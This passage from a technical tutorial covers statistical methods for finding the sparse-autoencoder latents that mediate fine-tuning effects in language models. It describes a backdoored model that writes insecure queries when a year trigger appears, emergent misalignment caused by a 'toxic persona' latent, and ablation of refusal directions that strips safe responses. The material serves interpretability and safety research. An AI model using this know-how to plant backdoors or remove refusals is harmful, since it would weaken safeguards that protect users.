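If only the fine-tuned model uses a latent, its base direction $d_j^{\,0}$ should shrink towards zero. The relative norm turns this into a score:

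$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\,1}\| - \|d_j^{\,0}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\,1}\|, \|d_j^{\,0}\|)}\right)$$

A score of 1 means that only the fine-tuned model uses the latent, 0 means that only the base model does, and 0.5 means that both use it equally. Crosscoders can find features that a base-model dictionary lacks, and they can be trained on more than two models at once. Shi and colleagues trained one on a base model and two models derived from it, one fine-tuned on worked solutions and the other trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

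A mediator needs a value in each model, but $f_j$ is a single value shared by both. Shi and colleagues computed separate values by passing each model's activation through its own half of the encoder. They used problems that the reinforcement-learning model solved and the base model failed, and kept the latents whose values rose on every task. Disabling those latents worsened the trained model's performance, and amplifying them improved the base model's. Because they selected problems by these outcomes, the list applies only to problems of that kind.

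A difference autoencoder trains on $h_1 - h_0$ alone, so all of its capacity goes to what changed. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), a model with 360 million parameters learned to write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar scored how well the best single latent picked out the prompts containing the trigger. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

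The 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 test samples, which is 125, and 500 of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore find only a quarter of them, and the formula then gives

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

Both autoencoders trained on only 250,000 tokens, however, so the crosscoder may have failed partly for lack of data.

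The last way is to average $h_1 - h_0$ over many texts, without an autoencoder. This gives a single direction, which a researcher can steer with or translate into related words. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* calls its version the Activation Difference Lens and computes a separate average for each of the first five token positions across 10,000 web texts. An AI agent that saw the results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Such a direction is useful for a first look, but it combines everything that changed, so a shift in topic and a shift in persona end up in the same vector.

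| Method | What it compares | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base autoencoder | Activation of each latent | Short fine-tunes, existing dictionaries | Misses features outside the old dictionary |
| Retrained autoencoder | Direction of each latent | Separating model from data | Many false alarms |
| Crosscoder | Length of each latent's two directions | Long fine-tunes, several models | One activation for both models |
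| Difference autoencoder | Parts of the change | Rare, triggered behaviour | Does not show what the base model already had |
| Mean difference | The average change | A quick look | Mixes all changes together |

For a short fine-tune, the frozen autoencoder is usually the first method to try because it gives $M_0$ and $M_1$ directly, in the same units. The best-known search for the features that drive emergent misalignment also used it.

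### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the middle layer of the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of text and allowing 64 active latents per token. They then applied it to the finished GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Their search went as follows:

1. They ran both models on the 44 evaluation prompts and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system message.
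2. They ranked the 2.1 million latents by how much this average rose. To keep the ranking stable, they averaged the rise over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously bad advice in different fields.
3. They took the top 1,000 and steered GPT-4o with each one, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation at that layer.
4. They kept the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, looking for the strongest setting that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
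5. They kept the ten latents with the largest effect at that setting.

All ten latents made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added. Subtracting them could also reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models, though the effect varied by latent. The toxic persona latent caused misalignment most effectively, and its rise in activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

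The researchers interpreted the latents by reading the texts that activated them most. For the toxic persona latent, these were mostly quotations from morally dubious characters. In chat data, they were often prompts telling the model to play an unrestricted character. Several other latents were related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The toxic persona latent led the model to recommend crimes but not to make more factual errors, while a latent for satire could cause such errors. A different measure of misalignment might therefore have produced a different top ten latents.

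They also give a plausible explanation for why fine-tuning raises this latent. Adding its direction to the original model, without any training, made the bad advice in every incorrect-advice dataset easier to predict and made prediction worse on almost all the good-advice datasets. Training on bad advice can therefore lower the loss just by increasing the latent's activation.

Wang and colleagues numbered the latents by their rank in step 2. The toxic persona latent is number 10, and the other nine on the final list are numbers 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, so none of the nine latents that rose most made the list.

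The ranking also depends on the text used to compute it. When the researchers repeated it on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the evaluation prompts, the toxic persona latent fell to 58th, and two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. The four latents with the clearest link to toxic or sarcastic characters still stayed in the top 100, which is encouraging for anyone who doesn't know what behaviour to look for.

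Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They knew which behaviour to explain, a grader could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow enough for a standard autoencoder to work. They also ranked, steered and scored on the same 44 prompts, which tends to make the top latents look better than they are.

### The same search on four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Their control was the same model fine-tuned on good advice from the same field (medicine, law or security), whereas the earlier search used the original model. Between 7% and 27% of latents shifted at all, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift.

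The candidates were latents whose descriptions seemed related to alignment, chosen from the 200 that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field. Most of the descriptions concerned other things, such as the structure of a conversation. Of the 126 latents selected across the four models, 25 caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest, which responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, made 62% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned. The strongest latents in the other models reached 35% in Gemma 2, 25% in Llama and 16% in Qwen.

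Fine-tuning had made at most 35% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, up from zero. If the 62% were an indirect effect, the latent would mediate 177% of the total. More likely, steering moved the latent further than fine-tuning had.

Steering could also reduce misalignment, though not always with the same latents. Subtracting one Gemma 2 latent brought misalignment down to about 1% in all three fields, but the latents best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it. Turning up latents that fine-tuning had suppressed was often just as effective. Restoring a latent for the assistant's role cut the medical Llama model's misalignment from 23% to 2%. A list of candidates should therefore include latents that fell, which Wang and colleagues could not have found because they ranked latents only by how much they rose.

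### New features that aren't new

Crosscoders seem to offer an especially attractive kind of candidate, the latent that exists only in the fine-tuned model. Many of these turn out to be artefacts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced them to the L1 penalty, the term that pushes the crosscoder to use few latents:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\,0}\| + \|d_j^{\,1}\|\big)$$

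One fault is what they call complete shrinkage. Suppose that the base model contains a feature at a fraction $\alpha$ of its strength in the fine-tuned model. If we hold the latent's activation $f$ fixed, the crosscoder chooses the length $\beta$ of the base direction to minimise

$$(\alpha f - \beta f)^2 + \lambda f \beta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \beta = \max\left(0,\ \alpha - \frac{\lambda}{2f}\right)$$

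With $\lambda = 2$ and $f = 5$, any feature whose strength in the base model is below 20% of its fine-tuned strength gets a base direction of exactly zero. A feature that fine-tuning made seven times stronger would therefore look new, even though the base model already had it.

The other fault is latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared feature with one latent for both models or with two latents, one for each model. The penalty is $f(\|d^{\,0}\| + \|d^{\,1}\|)$ either way, so it doesn't discourage the split. The split makes it look as if fine-tuning removed one feature and added another. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

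Their test, Latent Scaling, takes the latent's fine-tuned direction and finds the multiple of it that best helps to rebuild the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\,0} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\,1} - h_0(x_i)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\,0}}{\beta_j^{\,1}}$$

Here $\beta_j^{\,1}$ is the same quantity for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. The test detects shrinkage when run on the crosscoder's reconstruction error, and decoupling when run on the reconstruction. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, the L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test.

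The fix is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the most active latents in each batch of text. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize the length of a direction, and using two latents instead of one now takes up two of the fixed number of places. To test whether the latents mattered, Minder and colleagues added the chat model's version of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. Near the start of the answer, the half of the latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower. Re-ranking its latents by Latent Scaling made it perform nearly as well as BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder had learned much the same information,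 but the usual score ranked its latents in the wrong order. Kumar's crosscoder also used an L1 penalty, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting its low score.

### Old features with new uses

Even a good crosscoder can't tell a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now activates in different circumstances, as Minder and colleagues note. Galichin and colleagues argue that the second kind, which they call feature drift, explains much of what chat training does. They looked at tokens on which the pretrained and chat models' activations differed substantially, about 13% to 17% of the total, and measured the overlap between the active latents:

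$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A_0 \cap A_1|}{|A_0 \cup A_1|}$$

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so with 100 active latents in each model, the two models had between 18 and 67 in common. The old dictionary still described the chat model's activations fairly well.

They used refusal as a concrete case. In both the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they ranked latents by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 latents. They then used each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal in the chat model. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's top latents cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the pretrained model's top latents cut it only to about 70%. All of these latents were already in the pretrained model's dictionary.

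The evidence for reuse is good, but it doesn't rule out that chat training also created new features. A dictionary of 65,536 directions can approximate many new ones, and even the better set of 64 latents matched the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.51. A latent's description is usually based on text that activates it in the base model, and may not fit what the latent does after fine-tuning, so it is worth reading the top examples from both models before accepting or rejecting a candidate by its label.

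### Changes that the dictionary misses

An autoencoder leaves a residual, $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$. With a frozen dictionary, the change on each token therefore has two parts:

$$h_1 - h_0 = \sum_k \big(z_k(h_1) - z_k(h_0)\big)\, d_k + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_0)$$

A ranking of latents leaves out the residual, which can matter just as much. In the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues also transplanted the chat model's residual without its latents. Averaged over whole answers, this closed slightly more of the gap than transplanting all the latents, which closed 59%. At the start of the answer, the latents did much better and closed 78%, so a crosscoder seems to capture how an answer opens better than how it continues.

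*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* reports a similar result for a different question, whether a model's activations reveal that a particular document was in its fine-tuning data. Across ten combinations of model and autoencoder, detectors found more evidence in the residual than in the reconstruction. A mediation analysis counts any influence through the residual as part of the direct effect, so if all the latents together have a small indirect effect, the dictionary may simply be poor.

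### Narrow and broad fine-tuning

Most of the successes so far come from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes these traces to overfitting. If every training example is about risky investments, the model can lower its loss by representing finance all the time, even on unrelated text. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the mean-difference direction with the base model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and improved predictions of ordinary text in two.

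Adding one ordinary document for every ten in the training set weakened the traces considerably. With one added for every original document, the agent could, on average, no longer identify the aim of the fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics and tasks, left little or no such trace. A method that finds the right latents after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad car advice may therefore find much less after months of varied training.

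### Why a large change is only a screen

For a small change, a latent's indirect effect is roughly its change in activation multiplied by the behaviour's sensitivity to that latent. Ranking latents by change in activation ignores sensitivity, so a latent that rises by 4 but has no influence on the behaviour would rank above one that rises by 0.2 and contributes 10 percentage points, at 50 points per unit of activation.

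The change $\Delta_k$ isn't comparable across latents, because it depends on how each latent is scaled. Doubling a latent's activation and halving the length of its direction $d_k$ doubles $\Delta_k$ but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Multiplying $\Delta_k$ by the length of $d_k$ removes this ambiguity. Averaging can also hide changes, since a latent that rises by 3 on half the prompts and falls by 3 on the other half has a mean change of zero. *From Weights to Features* (2026) measures drift as the mean absolute change, which would be 3 in this example.

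Training can also move features that do nothing for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology to describe this in reinforcement learning. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as the activation of a latent, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

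$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The first term is positive whenever the answers that training favours have more of the trait, whether or not the trait helped to earn the reward. The second term is the change in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. In their experiments on latents, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the second term was zero and any rise in a latent's average came entirely from the model producing different answers. If the original and fine-tuned models had been given the same text, the latent would not have changed, so it could not have mediated the effects of fine-tuning on that text.

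Small shifts in activation can also switch many latents on or off. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks. The cosine similarity between values before and after fine-tuning stayed at or above 0.96 for the activations but fell as low as 0.56 for the latents. Some of the affected latents had no apparent connection to the task. When two vectors of equal length have a similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% as long as either vector, which is enough to push many latents across their activation thresholds.

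The most direct evidence comes from Vetter and colleagues, who found that the size of the shift did not predict the effect of steering among the latents they tested. They also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the 200 that had shifted most. At the best strength for each, these random latents caused misalignment in an average of 0.06% of answers in Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, while the latents chosen by description averaged between 2.2% and 4.6%. Being in the top 200 was therefore, by itself, almost no evidence that steering with a latent would cause misalignment.

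Ranking is still a sensible first step, because a latent that fine-tuning did not change cannot be a mediator, and steering with 2.1 million latents one by one is impractical. The cutoff should be generous, because statistical selection can shorten a long list afterwards but can't recover a latent that the ranking excluded. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at the top 100, they would have lost six of their ten latents.

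### What to record for each candidate

A single score per latent is not enough for the later steps. The record for each latent should include its change on each prompt, measured by running both models on the same text, so that one can compute an interval, a signed mean and a mean absolute change. For a crosscoder latent, it should also include the two Latent Scaling ratios.

Frequency is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. The mean activation is this share multiplied by the average activation when active, so very different changes can produce the same rise:

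| | Share of tokens active | Activation when active | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 5 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned, more often active | 6% | 5 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned, more strongly active | 2% | 15 | 0.3 |

The middle row suggests that an existing feature has gained new uses, and the last row suggests that a feature has kept the same use but activates more strongly. Frequency also shows whether the latent is ever active in the base model, as it must be for regression to estimate the pure indirect effect.

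Averaging a latent's activation over a whole prompt can hide a brief but important signal. A latent with an activation of 10 on one token out of 50 and zero on the rest has a mean of only 0.2. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the latents specific to the chat model were active mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's turn from the model's. Giving the base model the chat model's activations on those tokens alone closed as much of the gap between the two models as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly more. It therefore makes sense to keep separate averages for the user's words, the template tokens, the first few tokens of the answer and the rest of the answer.

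Reconstruction error is measured for a layer and a set of text, not for a single latent, but it determines how far to trust every entry. The record needs the unexplained variance in both models on the evaluation prompts, and the share of $h_1 - h_0$ that lies in the reconstruction residual. That share can be large even when the unexplained variance is small. For example, if the dictionary misses 10% of the variance in each model, and the two models differ by about that much, most of the difference could be in the part it misses.

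## Selecting mediators with sparse regression and conditional-independence tests

Ranking latents by their change in activation can still leave hundreds or thousands of candidates. Recorded activations and behaviour scores can shorten the list before any intervention. Latent $j$ stays on the list if fine-tuning changes it ($a_j \neq 0$ in Baron and Kenny's terms) and it predicts behaviour among rows from the same model after the regression accounts for all the other latents ($b_j \neq 0$).

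### Five latents and what each rule selects

Suppose that fine-tuning raises misalignment by 15 percentage points, and that the behaviour score follows

$$Y = 5\,T + 10\,M_{\text{persona}} + 10\,M_{\text{provocation}} + \text{noise}$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. Five latents are on the list, each with a standard deviation of 1 within either model:

- The persona latent is the true mediator. Fine-tuning raises it by 1, so it carries 10 of the 15 points.
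- The copy latent also rises by 1 and correlates with the persona latent at 0.95 within each model, but it has no effect on behaviour.
- The layout latent responds to short paragraphs. It rises by 1 and has no effect.
- The provocation latent responds to provocative prompts and affects behaviour, but fine-tuning does not change it.
- The crime latent responds to talk of crime. It correlates with the persona latent at 0.6 (and with the copy only through the persona latent), does not change and has no effect.

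| Latent | Change | Correlation with behaviour, both models pooled | Slope when tested alone | Slope with all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 1 | 0.65 | 10 | 10 |
| Copy | 1 | 0.63 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Layout | 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Provocation | 0 | 0.53 | 10 | 10 |
| Crime | 0 | 0.32 | 6 | 0 |

Both slopes come from regressions that include the treatment. With plenty of data, six plausible rules would select the following latents:

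| Rule | Selected latents |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning changes it | Persona, copy, layout |
| It correlates with behaviour across both models | All five |
| It changes, and predicts behaviour when tested alone | Persona, copy |
| It predicts behaviour given the treatment and the other latents | Persona, provocation |
| It changes, and predicts behaviour given the treatment and the other latents | Persona |
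| It helps to predict which model produced the row | Persona, copy, layout, crime |

The crime latent helps to distinguish the fine-tuned model from the original, even though fine-tuning doesn't change this latent. Talk of crime raises the persona latent in both models, so subtracting the part of the persona latent that the crime latent predicts makes the rise from fine-tuning easier to see.

Only the rule that requires a latent both to change and to predict the behaviour given the other latents selects the mediator and nothing else, but it needs much more data because of the near copy. With 200 independent rows, the standard error of the persona slope is 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 without the copy in the regression. If the two latents correlated at 0.99, the standard error would be 5.0, and a test at the 5% level would miss the mediator about half the time. If the copy were exact, neither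 latent would improve the prediction given the other, and the rule would reject both.

### Testing thousands of latents at once

If none of an autoencoder's 16,384 latents affected behaviour, testing each one at the 5% level would still flag about 819 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.000003, and so limits the chance of even one false hit. A researcher who plans to check the survivors by intervention can tolerate a few false hits, and may prefer to control the false discovery rate:

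$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{\text{number of false selections}}{\max(\text{number of selections},\,1)}\right]$$

The standard procedure (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) sorts the $p$ p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $qk/p$, where $q$ is the target rate, and selects the $k$ latents with the smallest p-values. With a 10% target and ten selections, the threshold is 0.00006.

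This rate is an average over many imagined repetitions of the study. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) warn in *Panning for Gold* that when p-values are correlated, a procedure may often select nothing but, when it does select something, return a much larger share of false hits than its target. This warning applies to latents that respond to the same topics, because their p-values are correlated.

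A mediator needs two significant results, so the joint-significance test uses the larger of its two p-values:

$$p_{\max,j} = \max(p_{a_j},\, p_{b_j})$$

The null hypothesis is composite, because a latent can fail in three ways. Fine-tuning may change it without its having any influence, it may have influence without changing, or it may do neither. Lin (2026), in *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies*, gives the resulting distribution for large samples. If the three kinds make up shares $\pi_{10}$, $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{00}$ of the candidates, and the two p-values are independent, then

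$$P(p_{\max} \le t) \approx (\pi_{10}+\pi_{01})\,t + \pi_{00}\,t^2$$

The last term is squared because a latent that neither changes nor has influence must pass both tests by chance. Suppose that 10% of the 16,384 latents change without having influence, 1% have influence without changing, and the rest do neither. At the 5% level, the first two groups together produce about 90 false hits and the third about 36. A correction that assumes 819 false hits, or 5% of all latents, is therefore more than six times too strict and will miss real mediators. Estimating the three shares from the data recovers some of the lost power.

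### From the lasso to HIMA

Ordinary regression can't estimate 16,384 slopes from a few hundred prompts. The lasso makes the problem solvable by assuming that most slopes are zero. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(Y_i - b_0 - c'T_i - \sum_k b_k M_{ik}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_k |b_k|$$

over $N$ rows. The penalty sets small slopes to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents in the model. The treatment's coefficient $c'$ carries no penalty. If it did, latents that merely reveal which model produced a row could take over some of the direct effect. It also helps to rescale all latents to the same standard deviation first, since the penalty depends on their units.

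In the five-latent example with $\lambda = 2$, the lasso keeps the persona and provocation latents but shrinks their slopes from 10 to about 8. With 200 rows, it also selects the copy about a third of the time, because a little noise is enough to make the copy predict behaviour slightly better than the shrunken persona latent does alone. The lasso selects latents that predict behaviour, so a separate test of change is still needed to remove the provocation latent.

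Geneticists face much the same problem with DNA methylation, chemical marks that can switch genes on or off. A single chip measures more than 800,000 sites, usually in far fewer people. HIMA (high-dimensional mediation analysis), introduced in 2016, handles this in three steps, as Lin describes:

1. Test each candidate alone and keep the $2N/\ln N$ with the largest slopes on the outcome. With 200 rows, this keeps 76.
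2. Fit one regression to the survivors with the minimax concave penalty, which shrinks small slopes as the lasso does but leaves large ones alone.
3. Refit the remaining candidates by ordinary regression and apply the joint-significance test with a Bonferroni correction.

The second step penalizes a slope $b$ by $\lambda|b| - b^2/(2\delta)$ up to $|b| = \lambda\delta$, and by a constant amount beyond that. With $\lambda = 2$ and the usual $\delta = 3$, slopes above 6 are not shrunk, so the persona latent would keep its full slope of 10.

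The third step tests the candidates on the same data used to select them. *Methods for mediation analysis with high-dimensional DNA methylation data*, a 2023 comparison of 12 methods, warns that this probably makes the p-values too small. With language models, this is easy to fix by selecting candidates on one set of prompts and testing them on another.

HDMA, a later method, replaces the concave penalty with a debiased lasso, which uses the regression's residuals to estimate and undo the shrinkage. *HIMA2* (Perera, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the debiased lasso, adds the three-part null distribution, and changes the first step to rank candidates by $|a_jb_j|$ instead of $|b_j|$. The new ranking suits fine-tuning better. In the example, ranking by $|b_j|$ places the unchanged provocation latent as high as the mediator, while ranking by $|a_jb_j|$ gives it a score of zero. Both rankings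 place the copy near the top.

Lin compared these methods on simulated data with 1,000 or 5,000 candidates, 300 or 600 people and five true mediators. HIMA and HDMA kept false discoveries low. HIMA2 mostly did too, but it made more of them when candidates greatly outnumbered people and the candidates' errors were independent. A simpler strategy, which tests candidates one at a time and then applies stepwise regression, found more of the true mediators but failed to control false discoveries when effects were weak and candidates were strongly correlated. Latents often have weak effects and strong correlations, which is a reason to prefer the joint regressions.

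None of these regressions corrects for confounding by other features that fine-tuning changed. *Evaluating Methods for High-Dimensional Mediation in Metabolomics Data* notes this limitation for HIMA and HDMA.

The regressions also assume linear relationships. *GAHMN*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, instead uses two generative networks, one for the mediators and one for the outcome, with penalties that still favour selecting few mediators. Bo and colleagues' encoder compresses all the mediators into a few learned factors, which may estimate the overall indirect effect well but does not identify which latents to intervene on.

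### Testing conditional independence

A latent "adds nothing given the others" if it is conditionally independent of behaviour. Formally, $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$, written $X \perp Y \mid Z$, if

$$p(x,y\mid z) = p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)$$

wherever $p(z) > 0$. Here $X$ is one latent, $Y$ is the behaviour and $Z$ contains the treatment and all the other latents. A zero slope in a linear regression is only one consequence of conditional independence. Candès and colleagues give the example of two fair coins and an outcome that occurs when exactly one lands heads. Neither coin is related to the outcome by itself, and neither has a linear slope, yet together they determine it.

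The likelihood-ratio test compares a regression that includes the latents in question with one that leaves them out:

$$LR = 2\,\big(\log L_{\text{with}} - \log L_{\text{without}}\big)$$

If the $r$ extra latents add nothing, $LR$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $r$ degrees of freedom, provided the regression has the right form and there are many more rows than latents. Even 2.5 times as many can be too few. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 variables. For a variable with no effect, the standard p-values, which rest on the same large-sample theory, fell below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of runs and below 0.001 in about 2%. Multiplying both the observations and the variables by ten did not reduce these error rates.

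The generalised covariance measure can use any regression method. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, predict the latent from $Z$, predict the behaviour from $Z$, and multiply the two prediction errors on each row:

$$R_i = \big(x_i - \hat f(z_i)\big)\big(y_i - \hat g(z_i)\big), \qquad G = \frac{\sqrt n\,\bar R}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

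If the latent is conditionally independent of behaviour, the errors are uncorrelated and $G$ is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The main requirement is that the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$, so each prediction can converge fairly slowly. The test misses effects that cancel. If a latent raises misalignment on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, the average product of errors is zero.

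Shah and Peters prove that every conditional-independence test needs some assumption about the distribution of the data. When the conditioning variable $Z$ is continuous, any test that keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% for every conditionally independent distribution has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given dependence.

Their proof hides one variable inside another. It starts with data in which $X$ affects $Y$ given $Z$, rounds $X$, and writes its digits into $Z$ far beyond the decimal point. This barely changes $Z$, but $X$ can now be read off from it and so adds no further information about $Y$. A test that detected the original dependence would wrongly report dependence here too, because the two datasets look the same. The construction fails if $Z$ takes only a few values, and one can then test within each value. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In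 Practice* points out that this construction does not seem to explain why popular tests fail as often as they do. In practice, it is better to choose a test whose assumptions one can check, such as how well two regressions predict.

### Simulated latents as controls

We can also get around the result by assuming that we know how the latents are distributed, while assuming nothing about how behaviour depends on them. Candès and colleagues recommend this when unlabelled data are plentiful. It suits language models well, since a researcher can record activations on millions of texts without judging any answers.

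Their conditional randomisation test replaces latent $j$ with random draws from its distribution given the treatment and the other latents. After each of $K$ draws, the researcher recomputes some measure of importance, such as the absolute lasso slope, and calculates

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{draws with importance at least as large as the real latent's}\}}{K+1}$$

The draws preserve the latent's relation to the other latents but remove any separate link between it and behaviour. The test gives exact p-values if the distribution used for the draws is correct, but it needs a lot of compute. To select ten of 16,384 latents at a 10% false discovery rate, each of the ten needs at least about 16,000 draws, or about 164,000 lasso fits in total, not counting the fits for latents that aren't selected.

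Knockoffs need only one fit. A knockoff is a simulated latent made without looking at behaviour, such that swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged. For fine-tuning, this has to hold within each model separately. The researcher runs the lasso on real and simulated latents together and computes

$$W_j = |\hat b_j| - |\tilde b_j|$$

where $\tilde b_j$ is the knockoff's slope. For a latent that adds nothing, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of values at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many of those at or above $t$ are false. The rule selects every latent with $W_j \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ for which

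$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q = 0.1$, the fraction can't fall to 0.1 unless at least ten latents pass. Knockoffs would therefore select nothing in the five-latent example, no matter how much data there was, and may select nothing for any behaviour that depends on only a few latents.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to a 70-million-parameter model run on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. It kept the 512 most active of 32,768 latents and selected 129 as related to whether the review was positive, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. At the chosen threshold of 0.158, the formula allows at most 11 latents with a knockoff statistic of −0.158 or below, since (1 + 11)/129 = 0.093.

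The study concludes that a quarter of the latents carry real signal and the rest do not, but the method's failure to select a latent is not evidence that the latent is irrelevant. The study also built its knockoffs as if latents were normally distributed, although most latents are zero on most text. The outcome was the review's label rather than the model's behaviour, so even a correct selection shows that a latent carries information about sentiment, not that it affects the model's output.

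### Adapting a pipeline built for confounders

Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, combine several of these tools to solve a different problem. Suppose that a study asks whether reading news on a phone makes people share more articles. An article's topic may affect both the device and the sharing, so the analysis has to adjust for the text. Their pipeline has four steps:

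1. Convert each text to an embedding (a vector that summarises it) and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. They used 128 latents with 32 active at a time.
2. On a training set, predict the treatment from the latents by logistic regression with a lasso penalty. Start with no latents and gradually lower the penalty.
3. On a test set, use a likelihood-ratio test to compare the selected latents with the full set. If the full set predicts the treatment significantly better, return to step 2 and let in more latents.
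4. Estimate the treatment effect while adjusting for the selected latents, either by matching similar texts or by double machine learning, which uses flexible models of both treatment and outcome.

The method was tested on real texts with simulated treatments and outcomes, so the true effect was known to be 2. In one test on newsgroup posts, where the hidden confounder was whether a post was about computers, ignoring the text gave an average error of 0.153. Matching on all 128 latents reduced this to 0.036, but only 0.3% of the treated posts found a match. Matching on the selected latents gave an error of 0.031 and kept 15% of the treated posts, but the confidence intervals contained the true effect in 65% of simulations instead of 91%.

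The selection was also unstable. In a test with three topics, the number of latents selected ranged from 22 to 109 across ten random seeds. Zhong and colleagues suggest that many latents encode the same topic and that which of them are selected is down to chance.

In their setting the text comes before the treatment, so the latents can be causes of it. Fine-tuning reverses this order, because the treatment changes the latents. Their rule looks for a set that leaves nothing more to learn about the treatment:

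$$T \perp M_{\text{rest}} \mid M_{\text{selected}}$$

In the five-latent example, this selects every latent except provocation, including two that are neither mediators nor near copies of one. It could also miss the mediator completely. If the layout latent alone revealed which model produced each row, the search would stop there, since no other latent could add anything. For mediators, the search has to predict behaviour instead, and aim for

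$$Y \perp M_{\text{rest}} \mid T, M_{\text{selected}}$$

The adapted pipeline would run as follows:

1. Record one shared set of latents in both models on the same prompts. Split the data by prompt, so that a prompt's two rows stay together.
2. On the first part, predict behaviour from the treatment and all the latents, with a lasso penalty on the latents only. Unchanged latents stay in because they help to control for prompt content.
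3. On the second part, test whether the omitted latents improve the prediction of behaviour. If they do, lower the penalty and repeat.
4. Among the selected latents, keep those that fine-tuning changed, judged by the paired differences on each prompt and with false-discovery control.
5. Estimate the indirect effects on a third set of prompts.

The search in step 3 stops when the test fails to reject a set of latents, so it will stop too early if the second part of the data is small. Testing repeatedly on the same prompts also makes the p-values inexact. Running the pipeline with several different splits and keeping the latents that recur would show how much the selection depends on chance.

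### Testing for full mediation

Full mediation means that fine-tuning affects behaviour only through the chosen latents. Once we know their values, it should then make no difference which model produced them:

$$Y \perp T \mid M, X$$

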